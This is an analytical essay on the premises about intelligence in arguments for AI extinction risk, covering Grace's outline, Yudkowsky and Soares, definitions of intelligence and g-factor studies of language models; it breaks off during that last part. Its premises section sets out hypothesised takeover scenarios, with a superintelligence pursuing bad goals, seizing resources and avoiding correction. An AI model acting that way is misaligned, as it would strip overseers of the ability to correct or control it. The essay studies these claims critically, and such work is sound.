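# Assumptions about intelligence in arguments for AI risk, and how to judge them

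## Writing out the argument and its premises about intelligence

The risk argument is that AI far more intelligent than humans would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction or permanent loss of power. Such an AI, called a superintelligence, would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so the argument depends on general claims about what intelligence is, how far it can increase, what it enables its possessor to do, and how it relates to goals. Most people encounter these claims within stories and comparisons in books and essays meant to persuade, so the first step in judging the argument is to list the claims separately.

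The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea over the following decades. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason well. The rationalist community, a loose network of people who like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs, grew up around the forum, and many of its members worry about AI or work on it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a book-length philosophical treatment and its best-known comparison, that human fate would come to depend on the machines just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then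 wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general readership.

By late 2026, discussion of this had spread beyond forums. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) said that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He also said that a weaker version, at least a 10% chance of extinction from a rush to superintelligence, had become mainstream among AI researchers. Survey evidence supports something close to this second claim. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

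Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, argued publicly that autumn with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker. On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and stood by the claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. The dispute continued into late November, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. Much of their disagreement is about intelligence, and they are not always discussing the same premise.

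### Grace's outline

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, wrote down the skeleton of the argument in order to list the holes in it. The version in Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has three parts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training may produce it even when nobody intends it, and "coherence arguments" (roughly, that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards) may push a system that is a little goal-directed to become more so.
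2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe. Nobody has a usable specification of human goals or a procedure for putting a chosen goal into an AI, and most goals give their holder a reason to control everything.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it. They might do so fast, through powerful new technology, strategic scheming or an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI and capability rises far beyond the human level in a short time). Or they might do so gradually, by accumulating resources.

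A fuller version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, starts with two additional assumptions, that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action against the danger. The second is included because the argument is meant to inform decisions about taking such action, so its conclusion is about what happens by default.

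Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Anyone who starts from this lower bar needs a further claim to conclude that such an AI could overpower everyone.

### From a passage to six premises

The outline leaves most of the claims about intelligence inside the reasons for each part. They are easier to see in a passage written to persuade. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. They write that something about human brains took people to the moon and put the fate of the planet in human hands. Since chess programs already surpass humans at chess, they ask what happens when AI outperforms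 humans in all domains. They then preview four chapters of the book: superintelligent machines would pursue ends (chapter 3), these ends would not be what any human intended (chapter 4), the machines would serve them better by taking resources that humans need to survive (chapter 5), and the machines could build their own infrastructure and rapidly make the world uninhabitable (chapter 6).

Six premises about intelligence come out of this, one of them with some outside help.

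1. The single-scale premise: intelligence is enough of a single quantity that one can rank minds, human and artificial, by how much of it they have. It makes chimpanzee, human and machine into steps in one direction, so that the first step can tell us something about the second.
2. The headroom premise: intelligence far above the human level is possible and useful. The authors rely on it when they go from chess to all domains. It supplies the gap between the AI and us.
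3. The power premise: a large advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in power over the world. The moon landing and the fate of the planet illustrate it for the past, and chapter 6 applies it to the future. With it, a gap in ability becomes an ability to win a conflict.
4. The self-improvement premise: sufficiently intelligent AI can make AI more intelligent, fast enough for progress to accelerate. Its contribution is speed, which leaves people less time to notice that something is wrong and fix it.
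5. The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Chapter 4 needs it, because it closes off the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want good things simply by being intelligent.
6. The coherence premise: more intelligent systems act more like agents consistently pursuing a fixed set of goals. This is chapter 3. It turns a bad goal from a quirk into a sustained effort, including an effort to avoid correction.

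The coherence premise belongs to the first part of Grace's outline, the orthogonality thesis to the second, and the other four premises to the third. Others divide the argument differently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, a critic, counted five assumptions. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a LessWrong post by a believer, also has five premises, though not the same ones.

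The self-improvement premise has to be filled in from another source. In the passage, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI doing research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, but they do not explain there how such an AI would come about. MIRI's *The Problem*, an institutional statement of the same argument, says that developers can quickly redesign and update digital systems, that AIs could do the same to themselves, and that each improvement would speed up the next. This premise is also the easiest of the six to remove. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in a review article for *Philosophy Compass*, treat rapid progress after human-level AI as a second argument, alongside the one about AI seeking power. If companies reached superintelligence by ordinary engineering, the rest of the risk argument could still hold without an intelligence explosion, though events would unfold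 more slowly.

Chapter 5 is not on the list because its claim is mostly about what goals require. The claim is a case of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. It depends on intelligence through the coherence premise because, as Grace points out, a system can tend to bring about some outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so, and such a system need not be interested in controlling everything.

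### Claims that are not about intelligence

A full statement of the risk argument also contains claims besides these premises, which are best listed separately. The most important is about training. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence *can* have terrible goals. To conclude that it probably *will*, Yudkowsky and Soares add a claim about how companies make AI today. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that an automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Developers thereby shape what a system does in training, but they don't choose the internal drives that will govern it elsewhere. Someone could accept all six premises, reject this claim, and expect developers to get the goals right. This is why Soares's one-sentence conclusion includes a proviso about current techniques.

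Timelines are also separate from the premises. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. If that forecast turned out to be wrong by fifty years, the argument would be less urgent, but the six premises would be no less true. MIRI's complaints about the AI companies (lax security, and a culture of moving fast and breaking things) and its proposal of an international "off switch" for frontier development are separate as well, so the proposal could be unworkable even if all six premises were true.

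### Two mistakes in extraction

It is easy to write a premise about intelligence in a stronger form than the argument needs, such as "Intelligence is unlimited". The dispute between Pinker and Alexander is an example. Pinker first objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and smart humans up to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that the argument needs far less: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent again, and at some point they will pass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but denies that anyone has a compelling reason to put the plateau at or just below the human level. MIRI similarly claims only that there is no ceiling *at human-level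 capabilities*.

Showing that an AI could not be omniscient does not refute the headroom premise. Researchers in the risk camp's own circle have published arguments against omniscience. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some tasks, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain, have low ceilings, so even unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill at them.

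The premise can also be stated too weakly. "AI will at some point be smarter than humans" does not support the conclusion, because an AI slightly smarter than the best human might not be able to overpower eight billion people. How much more the argument needs depends on who is making it. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and never rest. That version relies much more on speed and numbers than on better thinking, so an objection to one version may not apply to the other.

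The opposite mistake is to leave out a premise because it seems too obvious to write down. Yudkowsky and Soares call their point about chimpanzees and Nobel Prizes "overly obvious". It is obvious as a fact, but using it as evidence about machines assumes that what separates humans from chimpanzees is something in the individual brain, which a machine could have more of. Grace makes this assumption explicit, writing that the argument "claims (or assumes)" that the mental capacity of one human is the right bar for matching humanity's capacity to gain power. Grace also finds a related assumption, that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh any disadvantage in money, allies or social standing.

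A simple way to find such premises is to deny each one and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, if humans control the planet mainly because they share knowledge and accumulate it over generations, then the gorilla comparison no longer shows what one very clever machine could do, and the argument needs other support there. The power premise therefore has to be on the list, however natural it sounds.

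### Four kinds of justification

Once the premises are written out, each one needs support. Proponents offer four kinds of reasons, each with a different weakness.

The first is definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for what a system can do, however it works inside. In that sense of the word, a superintelligence would almost by definition be better than people at planning and invention. Definitions are easy to supply and safe to use as long as the word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, but they cannot show that the thing defined is possible.

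Mathematical theorems give stronger support, if their conditions hold. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the book's supplement, gives an example about scoring predictions. Say a system estimates an 80% chance of rain. If trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what then happened, it earns 0.8 on average by announcing certainty of rain, but only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) by announcing its honest estimate. If they use the logarithm of that probability instead, the honest estimate earns the most. Yudkowsky and Soares take results like this to show that prediction has an objective standard, on which good predictors converge, whereas nothing comparable determines the outcome a system steers toward. This supports the orthogonality thesis. For the coherence premise, they cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As they roughly state it,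 anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient (it wastes resources or passes up free gains) or well described by a set of probabilities plus a utility function, a single scale of how much each outcome is worth to it.

Analogies with humans and evolution are the most common kind of support in popular writing. Examples include the comparisons with gorillas and chimpanzees, and the opening of MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, which contrasts the human brain with the teeth and claws of the predators that dominated five million years ago. MIRI also uses evolution to support the headroom premise, arguing that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains but no similar constraint applies to data centres. Judging an analogy means looking for relevant differences between the two cases.

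The last kind is observed AI progress. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human player in three days. MIRI cites this as a sign that AI does not stay at the human level for long. Alexander cites successive GPT models, among which the best translators also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Of the four kinds, only this one changes from month to month, so older statements of the argument and older objections to it often rest on evidence about systems no longer in use.

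## Checking which definition of intelligence each step uses

The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found about seventy definitions of intelligence in the literature when they wanted one that would fit machines. Five definitions matter for the risk argument, each based on a different measure: goals achieved, goals achieved per unit of resources, skill at prediction and steering, test scores relative to other people, or efficiency in learning. An argument can start with one of these and finish with another without any single sentence looking wrong.

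### Achieving goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and summarized it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This goal-achievement definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside, and is close to what most writers on AI risk mean by "intelligence".

They then turned it into a formula. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and with a number, the reward. Trainers treat a dog in much the same way, since they can't explain the trick and can only hand out treats. Whatever earns reward in an environment is the goal there. The agent's score is

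$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward above 1.
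- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of program length halves it.
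- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the weighted sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter based them on Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average.

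On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that works out how probable every computable environment is given its history, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that, for the same reason, it is hard to build a practical test from the formula.

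Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank on their formal measure of intelligence. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain specialises in handling input from the human senses. So their formula does not by itself establish the starting assumption of popular versions of the risk argument, that humans are far more intelligent than other animals or existing software.

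### Why the ranking depends on the weights

A toy case has only two environments. A number puzzle has a 3-bit program, so its weight is 1/8. A bargaining game has a 5-bit program, so its weight is 1/32. Agent 1 scores 0.9 in the puzzle and 0.2 in the bargaining game. Agent 2 scores 0.6 in the puzzle and 1.0 in the bargaining game.

| | Puzzle 1/8, bargaining 1/32 | Puzzle 1/32, bargaining 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
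| Agent 1 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119 | 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 = 0.053 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.106 | 0.6/32 + 1.0/8 = 0.144 |

Agent 1 is more intelligent with the original weights, but swapping the weights makes agent 2 the more intelligent one by a wide margin, without changing either agent.

The weights can change because the length of a program depends on the language. A language with built-in commands for offers and counter-offers would make the bargaining game short to describe. Formally, $K$ depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter relied on a theorem that switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. But in the toy case, a change of two bits per game would reverse the ranking.

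Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of prior can change an agent's score. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence, and the weights in the formula are one. They take AIXI's first action and construct an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. Then they choose a prior that puts, say, 99% of the weight on this environment. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

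Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind their worst examples as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for ruling out unnatural machines. Requiring a machine to have a short translation into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments.

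Another option would be to rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent outranks another in this way across all computable environments, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's.

This hurts the risk argument less than it might seem, because the argument is about the actual world, with its physics, markets and people, and not about every computable environment. "More intelligent" can mean better at achieving goals in that world. But the claim is then an empirical one, and the mathematics of universal intelligence gives it very little support. In particular, the formula does not show that intelligence is a single objective quantity.

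### Optimisation, prediction and steering

Yudkowsky's early definition of intelligence, from 2008, was "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the future toward outcomes the system prefers, and Yudkowsky measured it in bits, by how rare equally good outcomes are. If one outcome in 1,024 is that good, reaching it takes 10 bits of optimisation. "Cross-domain" rules out bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can build what the other does. A person can watch both and build either. "Efficient" is there because natural selection produced both animals, but only through billions of years of trial and error.

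The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation by resources used makes little sense. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that a partial ordering might be the best available. A partial ordering leaves some pairs of minds unranked, so it would conflict with the premise that all minds fall on a single scale of intelligence.

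A commenter also questioned the use of bits as a measure. Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify (all ones or all zeros), so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings would play as a pleasant song, so producing a song counts for fewer bits, yet it seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short solution at once, and that it would be the harder one for a mind limited to random guessing. That is a fair answer about optimisation, but it also means that the bits measure how rare a result is, which is different from how intelligent the system that produced it must be.

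The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drops the division by resources and splits the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. The stock market is an example of prediction in a narrow domain, and the chess program Stockfish is an example of steering.

The logarithmic score, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their standard for prediction, rewards honest estimates and gives the same total however the questions are divided. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8 and dry ground a probability of 0.5 if the sky is blue, and both come true. The forecaster gets log 0.8 + log 0.5 if these are scored as two questions, and log 0.4, which is the same number, if they are scored as one question about "blue and dry". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other rule has both properties.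 They also expect good predictors with the same information to converge, because there is only one reality to check forecasts against, but they don't expect good steerers to converge.

The convergence argument is reasonable, but it only covers where predictors end up. While they are still imperfect, one may be better at predicting weather and the other at predicting wars. Saying which is better overall then requires deciding how much each kind of question counts, which is the weighting problem again. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against expecting a machine that only predicts, because good prediction often requires experiments, and experiments require planning.

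### Test scores and efficient learning

Psychologists who measure mental ability in people define intelligence differently. In a statement that Legg and Hutter quote, 52 experts called it a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning, among other things. IQ tests estimate it by comparing a person's score with the scores of a population, whose average is set at 100. The tests work for people partly because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, the pattern behind the g factor.

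Legg and Hutter give two reasons why a high IQ score can mean little for a machine. The scale is relative to a human group, and the tests rely on the test-taker not being just a bundle of programs, each written for one type of question. That is safe to assume of a person, and even of an ape, but not of a computer. A program built that way might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else. Yudkowsky made a similar point by imagining the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon.

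In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things, but a chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, allowing for how different the tasks are from what it has already encountered. By this definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and end up equally skilled, the one that needed less training is more intelligent.

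Chollet built a puzzle benchmark, ARC, on this idea. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition based on ARC, calls efficiency a fundamental aspect of measuring intelligence. The benchmark's successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. The designers changed the format partly because even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles became vulnerable once training data was aimed at them. Chollet had described in 2019 how systems can gain skill from training data in this way.

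*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to it. A system can also be dangerous without learning efficiently, since one that learned to break into computers from a vast amount of data can do as much damage as one that learned from a little. Efficiency does matter when a system faces situations its training did not cover, and a struggle with humanity for control would surely involve many of them. So Chollet's point mostly weakens the inference from test scores to performance in new situations, and does much less to show that highly skilled machines are safe.

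### What the machine is made of

If intelligence is defined by what a system does, it doesn't matter whether the system is biological. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn another kind of energy into motion. If intelligence is like this, then "only brains can be intelligent" means "only brains can do this work", and people can check that against what machines do. The definition leaves open whether silicon can do everything brains do.

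A common objection is that machines merely imitate thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block gave its best-known versions. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether a machine merely imitates thought. If the table succeeds at a huge range of problems, it is the kind of powerful machine they set out to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a machine that outdoes every human scientist might not be "truly intelligent" by some definitions, but point out that its impact would still be enormous.

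This is right about effects that have already happened. But the risk argument is a forecast about situations nobody has observed, and how a system works is evidence about what it will do in them. Block's table, for example, can answer only the questions its builder put in. Anyone who has seen a sample of a system's behaviour needs some reason to expect the rest to be similar, and how the system produces its behaviour is an obvious place to look for one. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by assuming success across the whole range of environments, which no tester will ever observe. So "it only imitates" is a bad argument that a capable machine is harmless, but it raises a reasonable question about how far good test results will carry over to new situations.

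### Whether the argument needs a definition at all

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a precise definition of intelligence is unnecessary. They compare intelligence to fire. A forest fire can burn someone who knows no chemistry, and people made fire long before they understood combustion.

That answers the objection that something nobody can define cannot hurt anybody, but it doesn't justify every use of the word "intelligence" in the argument. People had seen many fires, agreed on which things were fires, and learned from experience what fire does, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The argument depends on predicting what a quality known in modest amounts would do in a far larger amount, and everyday familiarity is a poor guide to such predictions. Someone who knew only campfires could not have said whether a fire could burn without air, or how large one could get, without learning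 something about fuel and oxygen. A comparable theory of intelligence, if there is one, would help a great deal here.

In 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether to expect a precise definition of intelligence, and compared intelligence with two other scientific concepts. Momentum has an exact equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Biological fitness is as indispensable to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". He was sceptical of it because human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy.

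In the comments, one defender of the momentum view said that messy examples do not rule out a simple general theory. Fairly simple physics describes what continents can be like, even though no simple equation describes the coastline of Africa. Another commenter answered that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The ordinary method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the methods that need fewer are more complicated. A commenter sympathetic to MIRI's research leaned toward the fitness view but thought that little depended on the choice, because the theory of evolution was worth discovering even though fitness is messy. A more sceptical commenter thought that a lot depended on it, because a loose theory can support direct conclusions, such as that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but engineers can't build many layers on it as they do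 with logic gates.

Ngo later narrowed the doubt to the idea of perfect intelligence. One organism can be fitter than another even though "perfect fitness" has no meaning, and perhaps one mind can be more intelligent than another even though "perfect intelligence" has no meaning either. Leike and Hutter's result fits this narrower doubt well, since AIXI, the best-known candidate for perfect intelligence, is perfect only relative to a choice of reference machine.

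The difference matters more at some steps of the risk argument than at others. If intelligence is like fitness, a claim that machines will do better than people at research or negotiation would still hold. But it would be much harder to justify reasoning from an ideal agent to real machines, as people do when they apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to future AI.

### The substitution test

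A reader can find out which meaning each step needs by substituting one definition wherever the argument uses "intelligence" or "intelligent", then repeating this with each of the other definitions. Under a given definition, some steps may be false, or doubtful enough to need evidence. Others may be true only because of how the words are defined, and so add no information about the world. The argument works only if a single definition supports every step through to the conclusion.

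Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly used several definitions to test the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on psychometric profiles and on efficient learning. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how far AI was replacing workers. These verdicts are weak evidence because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and the systems are now old. The paper is still useful because it shows that the same evidence can support or contradict the claim, depending on the definition.

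Here is the test on a short inference that often appears in discussions of AI:

1. This AI outscores the best people on hard tests, so it is more intelligent than they are.
2. A more intelligent party gets its way against a less intelligent one.
3. So this AI would get its way against people.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on mental tests | True almost by definition | Doubtful: high scorers do not automatically get their way |
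| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Needs evidence that the tests reflect success at goals in general | Nearly empty |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation (Yudkowsky) | Needs evidence about breadth and about resources used | Doubtful: a frugal mind can lose to a wasteful one with more resources |
| Prediction and steering (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Plausible for prediction, open for steering | Nearly empty for steering, doubtful for prediction alone |
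| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Does not follow: training may have bought the scores | Doubtful: a fast learner may start out with little skill |

No definition in the table supports both steps without further argument. The inference seems to work because readers naturally take "intelligence" to mean test performance in step 1 and goal achievement in step 2. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say the full risk argument makes a similar switch between its claim about superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis.

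Even "nearly empty" needs some care. In the toy case with the original weights, agent 1 has the higher universal intelligence but scores 0.2 in the bargaining game, where agent 2 scores 1.0. If a conflict between AI and humanity is more like bargaining than like puzzles, the side with the higher universal intelligence could still lose it.

None of this refutes the inference. The best way to repair it is probably to use the goal-achievement definition throughout and support step 1 with better evidence than exam results, such as success at long real-world projects, including ones with human competitors.

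The same definition supports the six premises of the risk argument to very different degrees. It gives some support to the orthogonality thesis, since it measures success at whatever the goal is. It supports the single-scale premise less than it appears to, because any overall ranking depends on how much each environment counts. It gives almost no support to the coherence premise, because a system that is good at reaching goals a tester sets may have no lasting goals of its own. The self-improvement premise is still a factual claim about AI research. The power premise becomes nearly true by definition, provided that the goals include ones that people would fight to prevent. But then an AI counts as far more intelligent than humans only if it can win such fights, so the headroom premise has to include the claim that such an AI is possible.

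## Testing whether intelligence is one quantity

The single-scale premise requires a ranking of minds, but the toy case with the puzzle and the bargaining game showed that the ranking can depend on how the tasks are weighted when each agent is better at a different one. How often this happens is an empirical question. If minds that are better at one kind of task are nearly always better at the others too, most sensible weightings will give about the same order.

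### The g factor and the comparison with strength

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. The g factor is a statistical summary of these correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews the human evidence and reports that the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores, and that g factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. So psychologists get almost the same ranking of people whichever broad set of tests they use.

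In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander argued that the case for AI risk only needs intelligence to be a concept like strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many smaller claims, such as that Tyson can lift more, has a better grip and would win a boxing match. Those claims correlate well enough that one word can cover them. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one could be the better boxer and the other the better lifter. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven may have no answer. Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations, 0.72 between scores on the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strengths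 of a person's two hands.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the premise requires a mystical essence of intelligence, but the two figures show less than they seem to. Both SAT sections are written exams that people prepare for at school, so they are about as similar to each other as two hands are. A correlation between exam scores and something like skill at running a restaurant would be a harder test of how broadly the word "intelligence" can apply.

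Alexander extends the argument across species. Humans would beat chimpanzees, cows and fish at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-3 at both. Alexander attributes the differences among animals mostly to their number of neurons and perhaps partly to the length of their childhood. He allows for exceptions, such as birds that navigate by instinct.

But the g factor describes differences among members of one species, and it does not necessarily apply to comparisons between kinds of mind. One reply to Alexander made this point with a "football quotient". Among American adults, knowing the rules of football probably correlates with playing it reasonably well. GPT-4 would do very well on the written part of a football test but could not take the physical part at all. People have nearly the same mental equipment (sight, language, long-term memory), so they often differ in things that affect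 all of it, like health or schooling. An AI system can lack a whole piece of that equipment, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter.

One reply is that most recent progress in AI has come from using more computation and data, which improve many abilities at once, so the amount of computation could play the role for AI that g plays for people. Researchers have since collected a lot of data relevant to this.

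### What a first component can and cannot show

Most of the studies start from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The researchers put all the tests on a common scale, so that each contributes the same amount of variation, and then look for the weighted sum of tests that captures as much of the total variation as possible. That sum is the first principal component. If there are $n$ tests and every pair of them correlates at $r$, its share of the variation is

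$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

Three tests that correlate at 0.7 have a first component with (1 + 1.4)/3 = 80% of the variation. At 0.2 the share is (1 + 0.4)/3, or 47%. That sounds like almost half, but three completely unrelated tests would already give 33%. The number of tests matters too: with ten tests at 0.2, the share is only 28%. So a percentage means little without the number of tests, and it is mostly a restatement of how strongly the tests correlate on average. (Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, tries to model only the variation that tests have in common and sets aside what is peculiar to each one.)

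A large first component also doesn't need a single cause, as in Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling model. Suppose a mind has 100 small elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 49 elements (70% of 70). If a test score is the sum of the elements used, the two tests will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The first component of three such tests accounts for 80% of the variance, as before, even though nothing in this mind corresponds to general intelligence.

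The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, offers another explanation of why abilities correlate. In this model, abilities start out independent and then help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, reads more, and improves other abilities by doing so. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even though no common cause produced the correlation.

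Krakauer therefore separates *psychometric* g, the statistical regularity, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that would explain it. The first is well established in humans, and the second is still in dispute. The regularity is enough to rank existing minds, but predicting that one ability will improve because others have requires a view about the cause. If the cause is a single capacity, increasing it would improve every ability, whereas in Thomson's model improving one element helps only on the tests that use it.

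### Factor analyses of language models

The newest of these studies, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, uses a snapshot of a public leaderboard from July 2026. It covers 421 model configurations, meaning models at particular effort settings, of which 96 have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among those 96 every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component holds 79.4% of the variation. (The formula above would give 81%.)

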